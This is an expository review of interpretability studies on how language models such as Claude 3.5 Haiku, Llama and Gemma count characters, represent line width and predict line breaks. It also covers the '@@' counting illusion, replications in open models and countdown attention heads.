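The break predictor is the most influential feature in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues define influence to include a feature's indirect effects on the output through other features, as well as its direct effects. But the ranking comes from one prompt, and the graph describes an approximate copy of the network.

Gurnee and colleagues therefore checked the features on more text, averaging their activity for each combination of characters left in the line and next-token length. The break predictor was active only when the next token was too long for the space left, whereas the boundary detector's activity did not depend on the next token.

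Capital letters complicate this rule. If the next word were "Aluminum", the next token would be the marker for a capital letter, which has no width and so always fits. But the marker must be next to the word it modifies, so the line should break before both if the word is too long. Break predictors are sometimes active in such cases, which suggests that Haiku can take more than the next token into account.

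Haiku also has *break suppressors*, which are active when the next token just fits and make a newline less likely. They are most useful near the edge, where a newline is usually a good guess but a short word may still fit. Both kinds of feature belong to larger families.

Some break predictors and suppressors also make all long tokens less likely. Gurnee and colleagues explain this as a way to allow for a wrong guess about the next word. Suppose four characters remain and Haiku expects " tin". A suppressor lowers the probability of a newline, since " tin" fits. If the next word is something else, it still has to be short to fit on this line, so it makes sense to lower the probability of " aluminum" and " copper" too.

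### One plane separates the two cases

To see how the network could predict line breaks, Gurnee and colleagues looked at the residual stream at about 90 percent of the model's depth. They averaged the vectors for each number of characters remaining and for each length of the next token, then plotted the averages for counts from 1 to 15. Each set of averages forms a curve, and the two curves lie in nearly orthogonal subspaces, so moving along one hardly changes the position along the other. Both curves bend only moderately, which fits the small range of the counts.

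After centring the data so that the overall average was zero, the researchers added every characters-remaining vector to every token-length vector for values from 1 to 15, which gave 225 sums. Each vector shows how far one of the two numbers shifts the average, and each sum estimates the combined shift. When they plotted the sums in three dimensions, a single plane separated the combinations in which the token fits from those in which it doesn't.

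The arithmetic is easy to follow if we ignore the bends. Let **u** and **v** be perpendicular directions of length one, and represent *i* characters remaining by *i***u** and a next token of *j* characters by *j***v**. The sum is *i***u** + *j***v**, and its dot product with **u** − **v** is

(*i***u** + *j***v**)·(**u** − **v**) = *i* − *j*.

| Next word, with space | Characters remaining (*i*) | Length (*j*) | *i* − *j* | Result |
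|---|---|---|---|---|
| " tin" | 8 | 4 | 4 | Fits |
| " silicon" | 8 | 8 | 0 | Fits exactly |
| " aluminum" | 8 | 9 | −1 | Does not fit |

The next word fits when *i* − *j* is zero or more, and the line should break when it is negative. One sentence in the paper reverses this, giving *i* − *j* ≥ 0 as the condition for a break, but the paper's description of the break predictors has the correct direction. The error doesn't affect the geometry, because the same plane separates the two cases either way.

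The boundary case also depends on whether the next word's length includes the leading space. In their study of Llama, Todd and colleagues count a line break as valid if the character count plus the length of the next word is at least the line width. This matches the rule here if the length leaves out the space. For example, "aluminum" has eight letters, and 42 + 8 = 50.

The orthogonal arrangement is convenient, but a plane could separate the cases without it. Any two directions not on the same line would work, and so would two exactly opposite directions, since the sum would then be *i* − *j* along a single axis. Separation would fail if both numbers increased along the same direction. The network would then store only *i* + *j* and could not distinguish 8 characters remaining with " tin" from 3 remaining with " aluminum", since both add up to 12. Orthogonality also lets later layers read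 either number without interference from the other. They may need the next word's length for some purpose besides breaking the line.

Once the two numbers are arranged like this, a break predictor needs very little extra machinery. An MLP unit can compute

max(0, *j* − *i*),

which is 1 for " aluminum" and 0 for " tin". A suppressor is slightly harder to build, because it should be active when *i* − *j* is small but not when it is large or negative. A few such units together could do this. These are illustrations of what the geometry makes possible, since Gurnee and colleagues did not trace how individual MLP units produce the features.

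Adding the averages also assumes that the effect of the word's length is the same however much space remains. But a break predictor is active only for certain combinations of word length and remaining space, so the real average for a combination may be some distance from the sum. The plane also has to work on the vectors of individual tokens, which vary far more than averages do.

### Testing the plane on real text

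On real data, Gurnee and colleagues used the plane to predict whether the next token should be a newline, and it achieved an AUC of 0.91. AUC, or "area under the curve", measures how well a score ranks two kinds of case. Here, it means that a randomly chosen position where a newline is correct has a 91 percent chance of getting a higher newline score than a randomly chosen position where it isn't. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking would give 1. The percentage of correct decisions can differ from 91, because it depends on where we draw the cutoff and how common newlines are.

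Gurnee and colleagues attribute the errors to the classifier, which uses only three dimensions of a much larger vector, and to Haiku's prediction of the next word, which can be wrong. If Haiku predicts " silver" with five characters left and the text has " tin", its vector should point towards a break, although the correct answer is to continue the line. This counts as an error even though the plane may have classified the vector correctly.

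The same problem affects the averages used to find the plane. Gurnee and colleagues grouped tokens by the length of the true next token, ignoring newlines, as if Haiku always predicted it correctly. In the example, they would have put a vector for a seven-character guess in the four-character group. Mistakes like this mix different lengths within a group and probably make Haiku's representation of length look less distinct than it is. Grouping by the word Haiku predicts as most likely would avoid the problem and help show how much of the error comes from each source.

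Wrong guesses about the next word may also explain some of Llama's errors. Todd and colleagues found that the first newline the model predicted came too early in 33.9 percent of cases. Training the model on the task reduced its average error from 13.5 characters to 4.6, but the share of early breaks fell only to 29.9 percent. Some of the remaining early breaks could be small miscounts, and others may have occurred because the model expected a longer word than the one in the text.

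An AUC of 0.91 is hard to interpret without knowing the AUC that the number of characters remaining would give alone. Newlines mostly occur near the width limit, so a score that ignores the next word can still rank positions well. Suppose the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word are each equally likely to be anything from 1 to 15. Ranking positions only by how few characters remain gives an AUC of 0.83. If words have at most nine characters, the AUC rises to 0.92.

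These figures aren't direct comparisons, because real word lengths aren't evenly distributed and Haiku represents the remaining space only approximately. But they show that we can't tell from the AUC alone whether the length of the next word helps. The activity of the break predictors is better evidence, because it changes with the length of the next token when the remaining space stays the same.

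The vectors also come from 90 percent depth, where the network has nearly finished its work, so they could reflect a decision that earlier layers have already made. An experiment could help test this by replacing the average vector for a nine-character word with the one for a four-character word, while keeping the number of characters remaining the same. If the model uses this geometry to decide, the newline should become less likely. Gurnee and colleagues ran similar swaps for the character count and the characters remaining, but don't report one for the length of the next word.

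### Words made of several tokens

The geometric analysis compares the space left with the length of the next token, but a line can break only between words. Suppose a tokeniser splits "interpretability" into "interpret" and "ability". With its leading space, the first part takes 10 characters and the whole word 17. If 12 characters remain, the first token fits but the word doesn't. The model has to break the line before writing "interpret", when "ability" is still two tokens away.

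Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that Haiku must need some mechanism beyond the separating plane for words like this. The features for a planned word may encode the length of the whole word, in which case the same comparison would work with a different value of *j*. The activity of break predictors before capital letters fits this idea, but that case is simpler because the marker has no width. Gurnee and colleagues also leave aside cases such as links and footnote commands, where it's less clear which characters belong to the next word.

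### Several possible next words

The aluminum prompt is unusual in having only one plausible answer. More often, several words of different lengths could come next. Suppose a sentence could continue with any of four metals and five characters remain on the line. The table uses invented probabilities to compare three ways to handle the line limit.

| Next token | Length, with space | No line limit | Move all long words to newline | Check only the likeliest word | Remove long words only |
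|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| " tin" | 4 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| " copper" | 7 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 | 0 |
| " zinc" | 5 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| " aluminum" | 9 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Newline | | 0 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |

If the model knows the width and the count exactly, the best method is to give the newline the combined probability of every word that is too long, here 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.40. The words that fit keep the probabilities they would have without a line limit. A model that checked only the most likely word would not raise the newline's probability, because " tin" fits. Removing the long words isn't enough either, because the softmax would share their probability among the remaining words.

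Gurnee and colleagues looked for the best method in Haiku by comparing its predictions at the end of a line with its predictions for the same text without newlines. If Haiku simply moved the probability of long words to the newline, the shorter words should have had similar probabilities in both versions. The two distributions were quite different, so Haiku doesn't seem to work this way.

However, removing the newlines also changes the kind of document the model appears to be reading, which could change its predictions for reasons unrelated to whether the next word fits. A useful control would keep the newlines and rewrap the passage at a larger width, so that every candidate word fits.

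The result is also consistent with Haiku considering more than one word. Some break predictors and suppressors lower the probability of every long token. Whether they are active depends on the length of the most likely next word, but their effects, together with a higher probability for the newline, could roughly approximate the best method. The accuracy of the approximation would depend on how well the strength of the break predictors tracks the combined probability of the words that don't fit. Gurnee and colleagues did not study this.

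### What a line break reveals about the next word

After the line break, the same comparison helps predict the next word. In the example with four metals, a newline with five characters left rules out " tin" and " zinc", because they would have fitted. Only "copper" and "aluminum" remain, so the probability of "copper" rises from 0.30 to 0.75 and that of "aluminum" from 0.10 to 0.25.

With the best method, the line break therefore does not reduce predictive accuracy. The model gives the newline a probability of 0.40 and then gives "copper" a probability of 0.75. Their product is 0.30, the same probability "copper" had without a line limit. A model loses accuracy if it predicts the newline badly or fails to use what the newline reveals about the next word.

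Haiku's early-break features, which respond to how many characters were left when a line ended, provide the information for the second step. In the aluminum prompt, eight characters were left, so the next word should have at least eight letters. This rules out "tin" but allows "aluminum", which has exactly eight. Gurnee and colleagues say these features are more useful for predicting what comes after a line break than for deciding where to break the line.

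The inference works only if the line ended because the next word was too long to fit. If a paragraph ends halfway across the page, the next word can have any length. The model also needs a good estimate of the line width, and an underestimate is safer than an overestimate. If the model took the width of the aluminum prompt to be 49 characters, the length of its longest finished line, it would expect a word of at least seven letters, which still allows "aluminum". If it took the width to be 52, it would expect at least ten letters and wrongly rule out "aluminum".

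## Why do inserted characters such as @@ upset the count?

Swapping two characters in a line for two others doesn't change the line's length, so it should still break in the same place. Haiku mostly behaves this way, but a few strings, including @@, make Haiku much less likely to predict a newline where one belongs. Gurnee and colleagues found this weakness by studying what the attention heads do and then writing a prompt to exploit it.

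### What the counting heads do in diffs

The researchers examined how the heads that matter most for counting characters behave in a wider range of text. Some of these heads normally attend from each newline to the previous one, which marks where the finished line began. In some documents, however, the same heads attended from the newline to the string @@.

This string is a delimiter in diffs. A diff lists the changes between two versions of a file, and programmers often produce one with Git, a program that stores a project's history. To save space, a diff shows only the changed passages and a few lines around each. Every passage starts with a header, such as this one from the paper:

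`@@-14,30 +31,24 @@ export interface ClaudeCodeIAppTheme {`

The numbers mean that the passage covers 30 lines of the old file, starting at line 14, and 24 lines of the new file, starting at line 31. After the second @@, Git repeats an earlier line of code to show which part of the file the passage comes from.

The header has 57 characters, but only 38 of them are code. If the project limits its code to 80 characters per line, only those 38 count toward the limit, because Git added the rest. A head that measured from the previous newline would overstate the length of the code by half, while one that measured from the second @@ would get it about right. Gurnee and colleagues similarly suggest that in a diff it can make sense to start the count somewhere other than the newline, but they don't test whether doing so makes Haiku better at predicting diffs.

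### The same string in ordinary prose

A head that attends to @@ in diffs may also attend to it elsewhere, and in the first layer this is almost unavoidable. Attention scores there depend on the embeddings of the attending token and the attended token (and, in most models, on their positions), and @@ has the same embedding in a diff as in a sentence about aluminum. Only competition from other tokens can change how much attention it gets. Heads in later layers receive vectors that already contain information about the surrounding text, so they could in principle learn to attend to @@ only in diffs.

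Gurnee and colleagues inserted @@ into the aluminum prompt without changing the line length, and this disrupted the newline prediction. The heads still attended from each newline to the previous one, but they also attended to @@. The researchers had predicted this shift from what the heads do in diffs, so it supports their explanation better than if they had fitted the explanation to the result afterwards.

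It is less clear which length goes wrong. The shift they describe is in the attention from newline tokens, where Haiku records the lengths of finished lines. But @@ could also affect the character count in the current line, because counting heads at ordinary words use the previous newline as their attention sink. These two errors would have different effects. Suppose that @@ makes a count start ten characters too late, and that Haiku takes the length of the last finished line, 47 characters, as the line width:

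| Which count starts late | Recorded length of last line | Count in current line | Apparent characters remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 47 | 42 | 5 |
| Current line | 47 | 32 | 15 |
| Last finished line | 37 | 42 | −5 |
| Both | 37 | 32 | 5 |

If the current line's count is too low, " aluminum" seems to fit, so Haiku should write it. If the finished line's count is too low, the current line seems too long already, which should favour a newline. But this second error could still make a newline less likely, because some boundary heads respond most strongly when the current line's count is slightly below the recorded length and might respond only weakly when it is above. If both counts were too low by the same amount, the errors would cancel out.

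Researchers could distinguish these cases by running the probes for character count and line width on the prompt with and without @@. Gurnee and colleagues report how the attention and the prediction changed for this prompt, but not the probe readings.

### Testing 180 strings

Any meaningless insertion might disrupt a language model's predictions, so the result for @@ means little without a comparison. Gurnee and colleagues therefore tested 180 two-character strings, inserting each at the same two positions in the aluminum prompt. Half repeated a character and half combined two different ones. The model gives the newline a probability of 0.79 in the original prompt.

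Most strings changed this probability only moderately, and the newline usually remained the top prediction. The researchers list seven strings that did substantial damage:

- @@
- >>
- }}
- ||
- ;|
- two backticks
- a backtick followed by a comma

Five of the seven strings repeat a character. If repetition made no difference, at least five of the seven would still do so about one time in five by chance, so this fits the researchers' conclusion that repeated and mixed strings have similar effects.

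Most of the seven strings look like delimiters or pieces of code, and several can mark a reasonable place to start measuring line length. Vertical bars separate table cells, and >> often comes before the wrapped text on each line of a quoted email. The researchers didn't trace each string to such a use, and it is hard to think of one for ;|.

The researchers also measured how much each string drew the counting heads' attention away from its usual target. Strings that drew away more attention tended to do more damage to the newline prediction, most clearly for pairs of characters from code. There were exceptions, since the researchers report a substantial shift in attention for many of the most damaging strings but not all of them, so some of the damage may have another cause.

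One possible cause is that a strange string makes the next word harder to guess. If the insertion makes Haiku less certain of "aluminum", some of the newline's probability should move to shorter words, even if the count is perfect. This might explain the moderate effect of most strings, but it doesn't easily explain why @@ has a much larger effect than other strings that make just as little sense in the sentence.

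Tokenisation is an even less likely explanation. Haiku's count depends partly on the number of tokens, so the one or two short tokens that inserted characters may add should make the current line seem longer and a newline more likely.

All 180 results come from variations on one prompt, in which the next word is one character too long to fit. This makes the prediction unusually sensitive to small errors in the count, so the size of the effect on this prompt is weak evidence of how often @@ would disrupt line breaks in ordinary documents.

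### Asking which text is shorter

In the aluminum prompt, Haiku compares lengths without being asked to. Gurnee and colleagues also directly asked it to compare the lengths of texts in a multiple-choice question. When they inserted @@ into one of the texts, Haiku could wrongly choose that text as the shorter one.

The paper reports that the effect remained when the answers appeared in a different order, so it wasn't just a preference for whichever option came first or last. The position of @@ also mattered. When the part of the text after @@ was longer than the other text, Haiku correctly chose the other text as shorter, so it wasn't just picking any answer that contained @@.

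The second check fits the idea that Haiku measures the text from @@ onwards, but it also fits a cruder error. The table shows two invented cases:

| | Text A in full | Text A after @@ | Text A at half length | Text B | Truly shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 30 | 12 | 15 | 20 | B |
| Case 2 | 45 | 27 | 22.5 | 20 | B |

A model that counted only from @@ would choose A in the first case and B in the second. A model that halved its estimate of the length of any text containing @@, wherever the string was, would make the same choices. To distinguish the two explanations, a researcher could keep the texts at 45 and 20 characters and move only @@. If Haiku counts from @@, its answer should change from B to A when fewer than 20 characters follow @@. If it halves the length, its answer should always be B.

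This matters because the heads in the aluminum prompt divided their attention between the previous newline and @@, a pattern that doesn't show a complete restart. We might therefore expect an estimate between the full length and the length after @@. The explicit question may also involve other heads, since Haiku must compare two passages of text rather than a line and a width.

### A wrong count or a different kind of document?

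Code-like characters could make a newline less likely without changing the count. In wrapped prose, a newline comes when the line is full, but in source code it usually comes at the end of a statement, regardless of line length. If }} or @@ makes the prompt look more like code, Haiku might give less weight to the line width and not predict a newline, even with a correct count of 42 characters.

The correlation with attention doesn't rule this out. The counting heads presumably learned to attend to certain delimiters because of how those delimiters appear in code, so the strings these heads attend to often also make a text look like code. Attention and newline probability could then change together even if neither affected the other. The correlation is better evidence that the damage doesn't come from strangeness alone, because equally out-of-place strings that received little attention generally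 did less damage.

Haiku's answers to the explicit question are harder to explain by the type of document, since Haiku doesn't have to predict a line break. But the type of document could still matter if Haiku takes everything before @@ for a header and compares only what follows, as a programmer might. In that case, Haiku has interpreted the question in an unusual way rather than miscounted.

A more decisive test would leave @@ in the prompt and restore the original attention pattern. The researcher would run the altered prompt but, in the counting heads, return the attention on @@ to the previous newline. If *A*ᵢ,ₙ is the attention from token *i* to that newline and *A*ᵢ,@@ is the attention from token *i* to the inserted string, the new weights would be

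*A*′ᵢ,ₙ = *A*ᵢ,ₙ + *A*ᵢ,@@ and *A*′ᵢ,@@ = 0.

Everything else in the network could still respond to the code-like characters. If the probability of a newline returned to about 0.79, the drop must have come through these heads' attention. If it stayed low, the change in their attention would be a side effect. If the result fell in between, with @@ lowering the probability to 0.20 and the repair raising it to 0.65, for example, the heads would account for about three quarters of the drop.

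Even a full recovery wouldn't prove that the count was the problem, because these heads may have other functions, like the line-width head, which also handles years and long words. A second experiment could leave the attention alone and correct only the count by swapping average vectors, as Gurnee and colleagues did on the unaltered prompt. They report neither experiment for the prompt with @@.

Moving @@ along the last line could help distinguish two explanations, even without access to the model's internals. If @@ restarts the count, it should have little effect at the start of the line, where few characters would be lost from the count, and much more near the end. If @@ only makes the document look like code, its position should matter much less. The 180-string test can't distinguish these explanations because it always used the same positions.

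### The comparison with visual illusions

Gurnee and colleagues call these effects "visual illusions", after drawings that make people misjudge length. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines seem different in length because the arrowheads at their ends point in different directions. In the Ponzo illusion, two equal bars lie across converging lines, like sleepers on a railway track, and the bar that seems further away looks longer. The researchers consider the explicit question closer to these illusions than the aluminum prompt is, because the question also asks for a direct comparison.

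The researchers find it suggestive that, in both human vision and the model, context changes an estimate because of something learned about that context. Converging lines usually indicate depth, and if two objects look the same size, the one further away must be larger. This inference helps people judge size in a landscape but can mislead them when the lines are drawn on a flat page. Similarly, @@ may be a good place to start measuring in a diff, but measuring from it in a sentence about chemistry would give the wrong count. The researchers offer this misapplied learning as one possible interpretation of their results and don't claim a direct analogy with human vision.

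Unlike the arrowheads in the Müller-Lyer drawing, which are not part of the length people judge, @@ is part of the text Haiku has to measure. The effects also differ, because the illusion makes a line look somewhat longer or shorter, while a restarted count would leave out everything before the restart.

People also keep seeing the Müller-Lyer illusion after they have measured the lines and know they are equal. It isn't known whether Haiku's error is as persistent. A researcher could test this by beginning the prompt with a note that @@ is ordinary text and counts as two characters. The note couldn't change the scores that first-layer heads give to @@, since those depend only on the tokens and perhaps their positions. Later layers could use the note to correct the estimate, but only if they still had the information needed to recover the true length.

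## Does the same pattern appear in other models and other layouts?

Claude 3.5 Haiku is a closed model, so researchers outside Anthropic can't repeat the experiments on it. But they can look for the same mechanism in open models, whose weights anyone can download. Viacheslav Sinii and Nikita Balagansky of T-Tech did this with five model families: OpenAI's GPT-2, EleutherAI's Pythia, Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen.

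They took 1,000 documents from FineWeb, a public collection of web text. None of the documents contained newlines, and each filled at least 10 lines when wrapped at 150 characters. At the end of each line, they checked whether the model's top prediction was a newline.

Some tokenisers merge a newline with spaces or other characters, so T-Tech counted any token containing a newline as a break. This makes the models comparable, but it also counts a double newline as correct, even though that would start a new paragraph.

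| Models | Correct newlines |
|---|---|
| GPT-2, four sizes | 12.3–19.7% |
| Pythia-160m | 36.1% |
| Pythia-410m | 63.8% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 39.0% |
| Qwen3, 1.7B and larger | 60.7–67.8% |
| Gemma-3 | 63.9–75.1% |
| Gemma-2 | 71.1–78.1% |

The GPT-2 models gave newlines an average probability of only 0.05 to 0.10 at the correct positions, compared with 0.39 for Pythia-410m and 0.58 for Gemma-2-9B.

Even a model that counted perfectly would score below 100 percent, because it would sometimes guess the next word wrong and couldn't know where the first line should end. A 10-line document has nine line breaks, so if T-Tech included the first one, that alone could lower the score by up to 11 percentage points. But the test covers only places where a newline belongs. A model that predicted a newline after every word would score 100 percent, and the early breaks that are common in Llama would not affect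 the score.

### Training data or size?

GPT-2-XL has more than three times as many parameters as Pythia-410m, yet its accuracy is 44 points lower. T-Tech concludes that size alone isn't enough and that the difference depends more on how much formatted text a model's training data contained. This is plausible because Pythia's training corpus, the Pile, includes source code, emails and court opinions, which are often hard-wrapped, while GPT-2 was trained on ordinary web pages.

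But T-Tech did not measure how much hard-wrapped text either corpus contains, and the two families also differ in their tokenisers and in how they encode token positions. Training the same network twice, once with hard-wrapped text and once without, would be more convincing.

Accuracy also rises with model size, at least among small models. The Pythia models all learned from the same corpus, yet accuracy rose from 36 percent at 160 million parameters to 64 percent at 410 million. Qwen3's accuracy rose by a similar amount between 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. Beyond those sizes, adding parameters helped little, and a larger Pythia model reached only 66.4 percent.

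The choice of width may also put some models at a disadvantage. Emails and source code often wrap at around 80 characters, so a 150-character line is unusual. Todd and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on widths up to 300 and found that its errors grew with the width. GPT-2 might do better on narrower text, which was probably more common in its training data.

### The count inside the models

T-Tech trained a linear regression at every layer of seven models to predict the number of characters since the last newline. The table shows each model's best layer. The typical errors are calculated from R², assuming that every count up to 150 is equally common.

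| Model | Best layer | R² | Typical error, in characters | Variance of the averages in three components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 11 | 0.87 | 16 | 93.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5 | 0.85 | 17 | 95.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 0.79 | 20 | 97.1% |
| Pythia-160m | 3 | 0.74 | 22 | 95.4% |
| Pythia-410m | 6 | 0.72 | 23 | 97.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 18 | 0.49 | 31 | 98.2% |
| GPT-2 | 6 | 0.36 | 35 | 78.8% |

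These readouts are much less accurate than the one from Haiku, where the typical error was about five characters. An error of 16 characters is three or four words, which is hard to reconcile with placing more than 70 percent of newlines correctly, so the better models probably hold a more precise count than the regression can recover.

The comparison between models supports the same conclusion. Gemma-3-4B has a much lower R² than Pythia-160m, but every Gemma-3 model T-Tech tested was far better at predicting newlines. If the count lies on a strongly bent curve, a straight-line fit could capture it poorly even though later layers can still use it. A classifier with a separate direction for each count, like the one Gurnee and colleagues trained on Haiku, would be a fairer test.

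T-Tech stresses that the best layer for reading out the count was never one of the first two, unlike in Haiku. The difference is smaller than it sounds, because Haiku's count also kept getting sharper over its first four layers. The best layer is only where the readout peaks, so a usable count could appear earlier. Layer 5 is still early in Llama, which has 32 layers.

The late peak in Gemma-3-4B is more puzzling. The probe works best about halfway through the network, and by that point Haiku has already computed the distance to the edge. T-Tech used only one line width, so the count determines that distance, and the probe may have found a different quantity in Gemma-3 than in Llama.

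Three principal components are enough to describe the average vectors in most of the models, but Haiku needs six to capture 95 percent of the variance. The packing argument for Haiku's ripples may explain this. If a model's count is coarse, neighbouring counts don't need to be far apart, so a gently bent curve in few dimensions is enough. Gemma-2-9B, which has the best readout, fits this idea because a fourth component raises the explained variance from 93.9 to 97.6 percent, while three more components add less than one point in Llama. This is only one example, and the studies also differ in their data, since the Haiku averages combine 28 widths.

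Two teams have examined Llama-3.1-8B, and their results agree well. Todd and colleagues also found that the readout was best at layer 5, and that three components explained nearly the same share of variance as in the other study. But they too fitted their probes and averages on FineWeb text, with the probes at a width of 150, so the agreement doesn't show that the same shape would appear at other widths.

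### A curve that turns once

The average vectors for Llama look like a helix. To measure how fast it turns, T-Tech calculated each vector's angle in the plane of the first two components and fitted a straight line to the angles. According to the fits, the angle completes a full turn every 154.7 characters for Llama, 154.2 for Qwen3-8B and 155.1 for Gemma-2-9B.

It would be a strange coincidence for three models with different tokenisers to settle on the same period, just above the longest line in the test. T-Tech notes the match with the line length. A simple example shows how the number could come from the range of the data. Suppose the average for count *c* sits at

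(cos(π*c*/150), cos(2π*c*/150)).

These are the two slowest waves for an open interval of 150 counts. Together they trace a parabola, which never returns to its starting point. Yet a point moving along it sweeps through 270 degrees around the origin, or 1.8 degrees per character. Fitting a straight line to the angle gives a "period" of about 170 characters with an R² of 0.99. In the four models that T-Tech measured this way, the angle changes by an average of 1.76 to 1.94 degrees per character.

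GPT-2 is one of the four, although it is poor at the task. Its fitted period is 177 characters, but the angle moves in the expected direction in only 57.7 percent of steps, compared with 99.2 percent in Llama. A fitted period alone is therefore weak evidence of a counting mechanism.

T-Tech also reports that the helix turns anticlockwise in Llama and Qwen3 but clockwise in Gemma-2 and GPT-2. This difference has no meaning, because PCA doesn't determine the sign of a component, and flipping one component's sign reverses the direction of the curve.

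Longer lines provide a better test of whether Llama's count repeats every 155 characters. If it does, the curve should go round almost twice on a 300-character line. Todd and colleagues found no second turn in the three directions they examined. In those directions, an ideal helix explained 69 percent of the variance for counts from 20 to 150, but only 18 percent for counts from 20 to 300. They had chosen the directions using 150-character lines, so a second turn could still exist in other directions. The evidence supports a smooth, bent curve for the count in Llama, but not one that repeats at a fixed interval.

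### Features with hills

T-Tech then looked for count features in public sparse dictionaries for Llama, Gemma-2 and GPT-2. They ranked features by how much their average activity changed with position in the line. Many of the top features have hill-shaped responses, like those in Haiku. One Llama feature peaks near character 62 and one Gemma-2 feature near character 69. The peaks of each model's top 20 features cover almost the whole line.

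Since every line had the same width, a feature that peaks at character 62 could equally be responding to 88 characters remaining. In GPT-2, the features' peaks also cover the line, even though the model rarely predicts the newline. Its features are less tidy and respond more at the ends of the line. Finding such features in a model therefore doesn't show that it can count well enough to break lines.

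The researchers also projected the average vectors onto the space that the selected features span. In Llama and Gemma-2, the projected curve nearly matched the original in the first five components. This is a weaker test than the one on Haiku, where Gurnee and colleagues rebuilt the curve from the features' activities. A projection can reproduce a curve whenever the features' directions span the right space, even if their activities predict the count poorly.

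### Changing the count in Llama

T-Tech ran no interventions, did not look for boundary heads and did not test inserted strings such as @@. Todd and colleagues had already supplied some of the causal evidence by showing that deleting the main count directions makes Llama much worse at breaking lines. They also tried to improve Llama's count.

They trained a small set of extra weights in Llama's first six layers to move the average count vectors towards an ideal helix. The training never rewarded the model for predicting newlines correctly, but its average linebreaking error still fell from 13.5 characters to 7.3. Several comparisons help explain why:

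| Training target | Average error, in characters |
|---|---|
| None (original Llama) | 13.5 |
| Ideal helix, in the directions that hold the count | 7.3 |
| The count as a plain number | 7.9 |
| Evenly spaced points on a line | 8.4 |
| Ideal helix, in three random directions | 10.6 |
| Correct next tokens | 4.6 |

Making the count easier to read clearly helps, but the helix is only slightly better than a plain number. Even a helix in random directions removes almost half as much error as one in the right directions, so part of the benefit must come from something other than cleaning up Llama's existing curve. When the researchers copied only the improved helix coordinates into the original model, the error barely changed, falling to 12.9. The experiment is good evidence that a better count improves line breaks, but much weaker evidence that Llama depends on a helix shape.

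Llama also makes errors that aren't miscounts. With only one to three earlier lines to learn from, it missed by an average of 32.9 characters, which ordinary training on the task reduced to 6.8. Without that training, the model sometimes predicts a newline 40 to more than 100 characters too early. These large errors look more like predicting the end of a paragraph, or failing to recognise that the text has a fixed width, than like miscounting.

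Neither team searched for the heads that compare the count with the line width. Gurnee and colleagues shared attribution graphs for a fixed-width prompt in two small open models, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3 4B. They built the graphs with transcoders, sparse dictionaries that imitate an MLP's calculation instead of just describing its output. They do not report a mechanism for either model, but other researchers could use the graphs as a starting point.

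The graphs are on Neuronpedia, a website for inspecting language models' features. Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* says its graph tool has added steering, which lets users change a feature's strength and see how the prediction changes. A reader could use this to check whether a feature for a nearly full line makes a newline more likely. Finding a boundary head would take more work, such as QK attribution.

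### Counting down to other limits

The best evidence for a similar comparison in another model comes from tasks without line wrapping. In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) studied Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a much larger relative of the Llama model above. They asked it to write sentences of a given length that ended in a given word, such as a 10-word sentence ending in "telescope". The model almost always got the length right for targets below 11 words.

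To find where the model keeps the target, they ran it on two prompts with different target lengths. At the token "-word", which follows the number, they copied the model's internal state from the prompt with the shorter target into the other. The model then tended to produce the final word early, as if it had been given the shorter target. This worked from about layer 4 to layer 18 and then mostly stopped, which suggests that by that point the model has already copied the target's information to later tokens.

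The researchers call three attention heads in layer 18 *countdown heads*. One is most active fairly early in the sentence, another becomes active around the middle, and the third peaks just before the end. Their ranges overlap, much like those of Haiku's boundary heads.

The same heads also respond when the model has to infer the limit. The researchers gave Llama prompts with several random strings of equal length, each between backticks. In prompts with strings of 30, 40 or 50 characters, they replaced the model's state at the closing backticks with its state from prompts with strings of 10 to 24 characters. Llama then predicted that the next string would end at roughly the shorter length.

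This closely resembles how Haiku stores line lengths on newlines. The experiment also varies the limit, so a fixed link between position and distance to the end can't explain its results.

Dunefsky and colleagues then compared the heads' queries, which carry the current position, with their keys, which carry the target length. Both lie on curves. In two heads, queries and keys match best when the position roughly equals the target, while the third head matches earlier positions with longer targets. All three heads share the same keys, so they must differ in their queries. The similarities between queries and keys also show ringing.

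Ringing alone is weak evidence of a shared mechanism, since many ordered quantities produce it. The case is stronger here because the researchers also found where the limit is stored, changed it, and identified heads that compare it with the position. But two of the three authors also worked on the Haiku study, so this isn't a fully independent replication. The researchers also didn't test line wrapping, and Llama may use different heads for it.

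To see where else the heads are active, the researchers built probes from the heads' output and ran them on 10,000 samples from the Pile and 5,000 chat conversations. The probes responded near the ends of tweets quoted in news articles, DNA sequences, cryptographic hashes and the padded cells of plain-text tables. The table cells are the closest to wrapped text, because each has a fixed width that the model can infer from the row above. The researchers picked these examples by hand from the strongest responses, so the examples show the variety of uses but not how common those uses are.

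### Rows and columns

Haiku also tracks position in tables. Gurnee and colleagues gave it 20 synthetic tables in Markdown, which separates cells with vertical bars. They found one family of features that responds to the row number and another that responds to the column number. Both families are active on the vertical bars, just as the line-width features are active on newlines.

Information about the current row and column helps the model predict what belongs in a table cell. In a table of countries and populations, for example, the model can use the column position to predict a number in the second column. The row number could help when the first column is a numbered list.

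The researchers trained probes for each row and column number in larger tables. The similarity between probes rises and falls as their numbers get further apart, and in three dimensions the row probes and the column probes each form the baseball-seam curve. Haiku is counting rows and cells here, which can contain any number of characters, so the shape isn't specific to counting characters.

This doesn't show that Haiku uses the same heads to count rows, and Gurnee and colleagues report no interventions on the table features. Replacing the average vector for column 2 with the one for column 3 would show whether Haiku uses the column count. If it does, the model should then predict the kind of entry that belongs in the next column.

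## What do sparse features show, and what does the geometry add?

Gurnee and colleagues describe Haiku's counts both as families of sparse features and as curves. The curves are the simpler description, but they are easy to draw only if you already know which quantity to plot, and the researchers didn't know that when the project began.

### How the researchers found the mechanism

The researchers first tried to work without features, partly to test whether features were useful. They made little progress with probes and swaps alone because they were looking for a blend of count and width, didn't expect the width to be represented only at newlines, and began with one-dimensional regressions.

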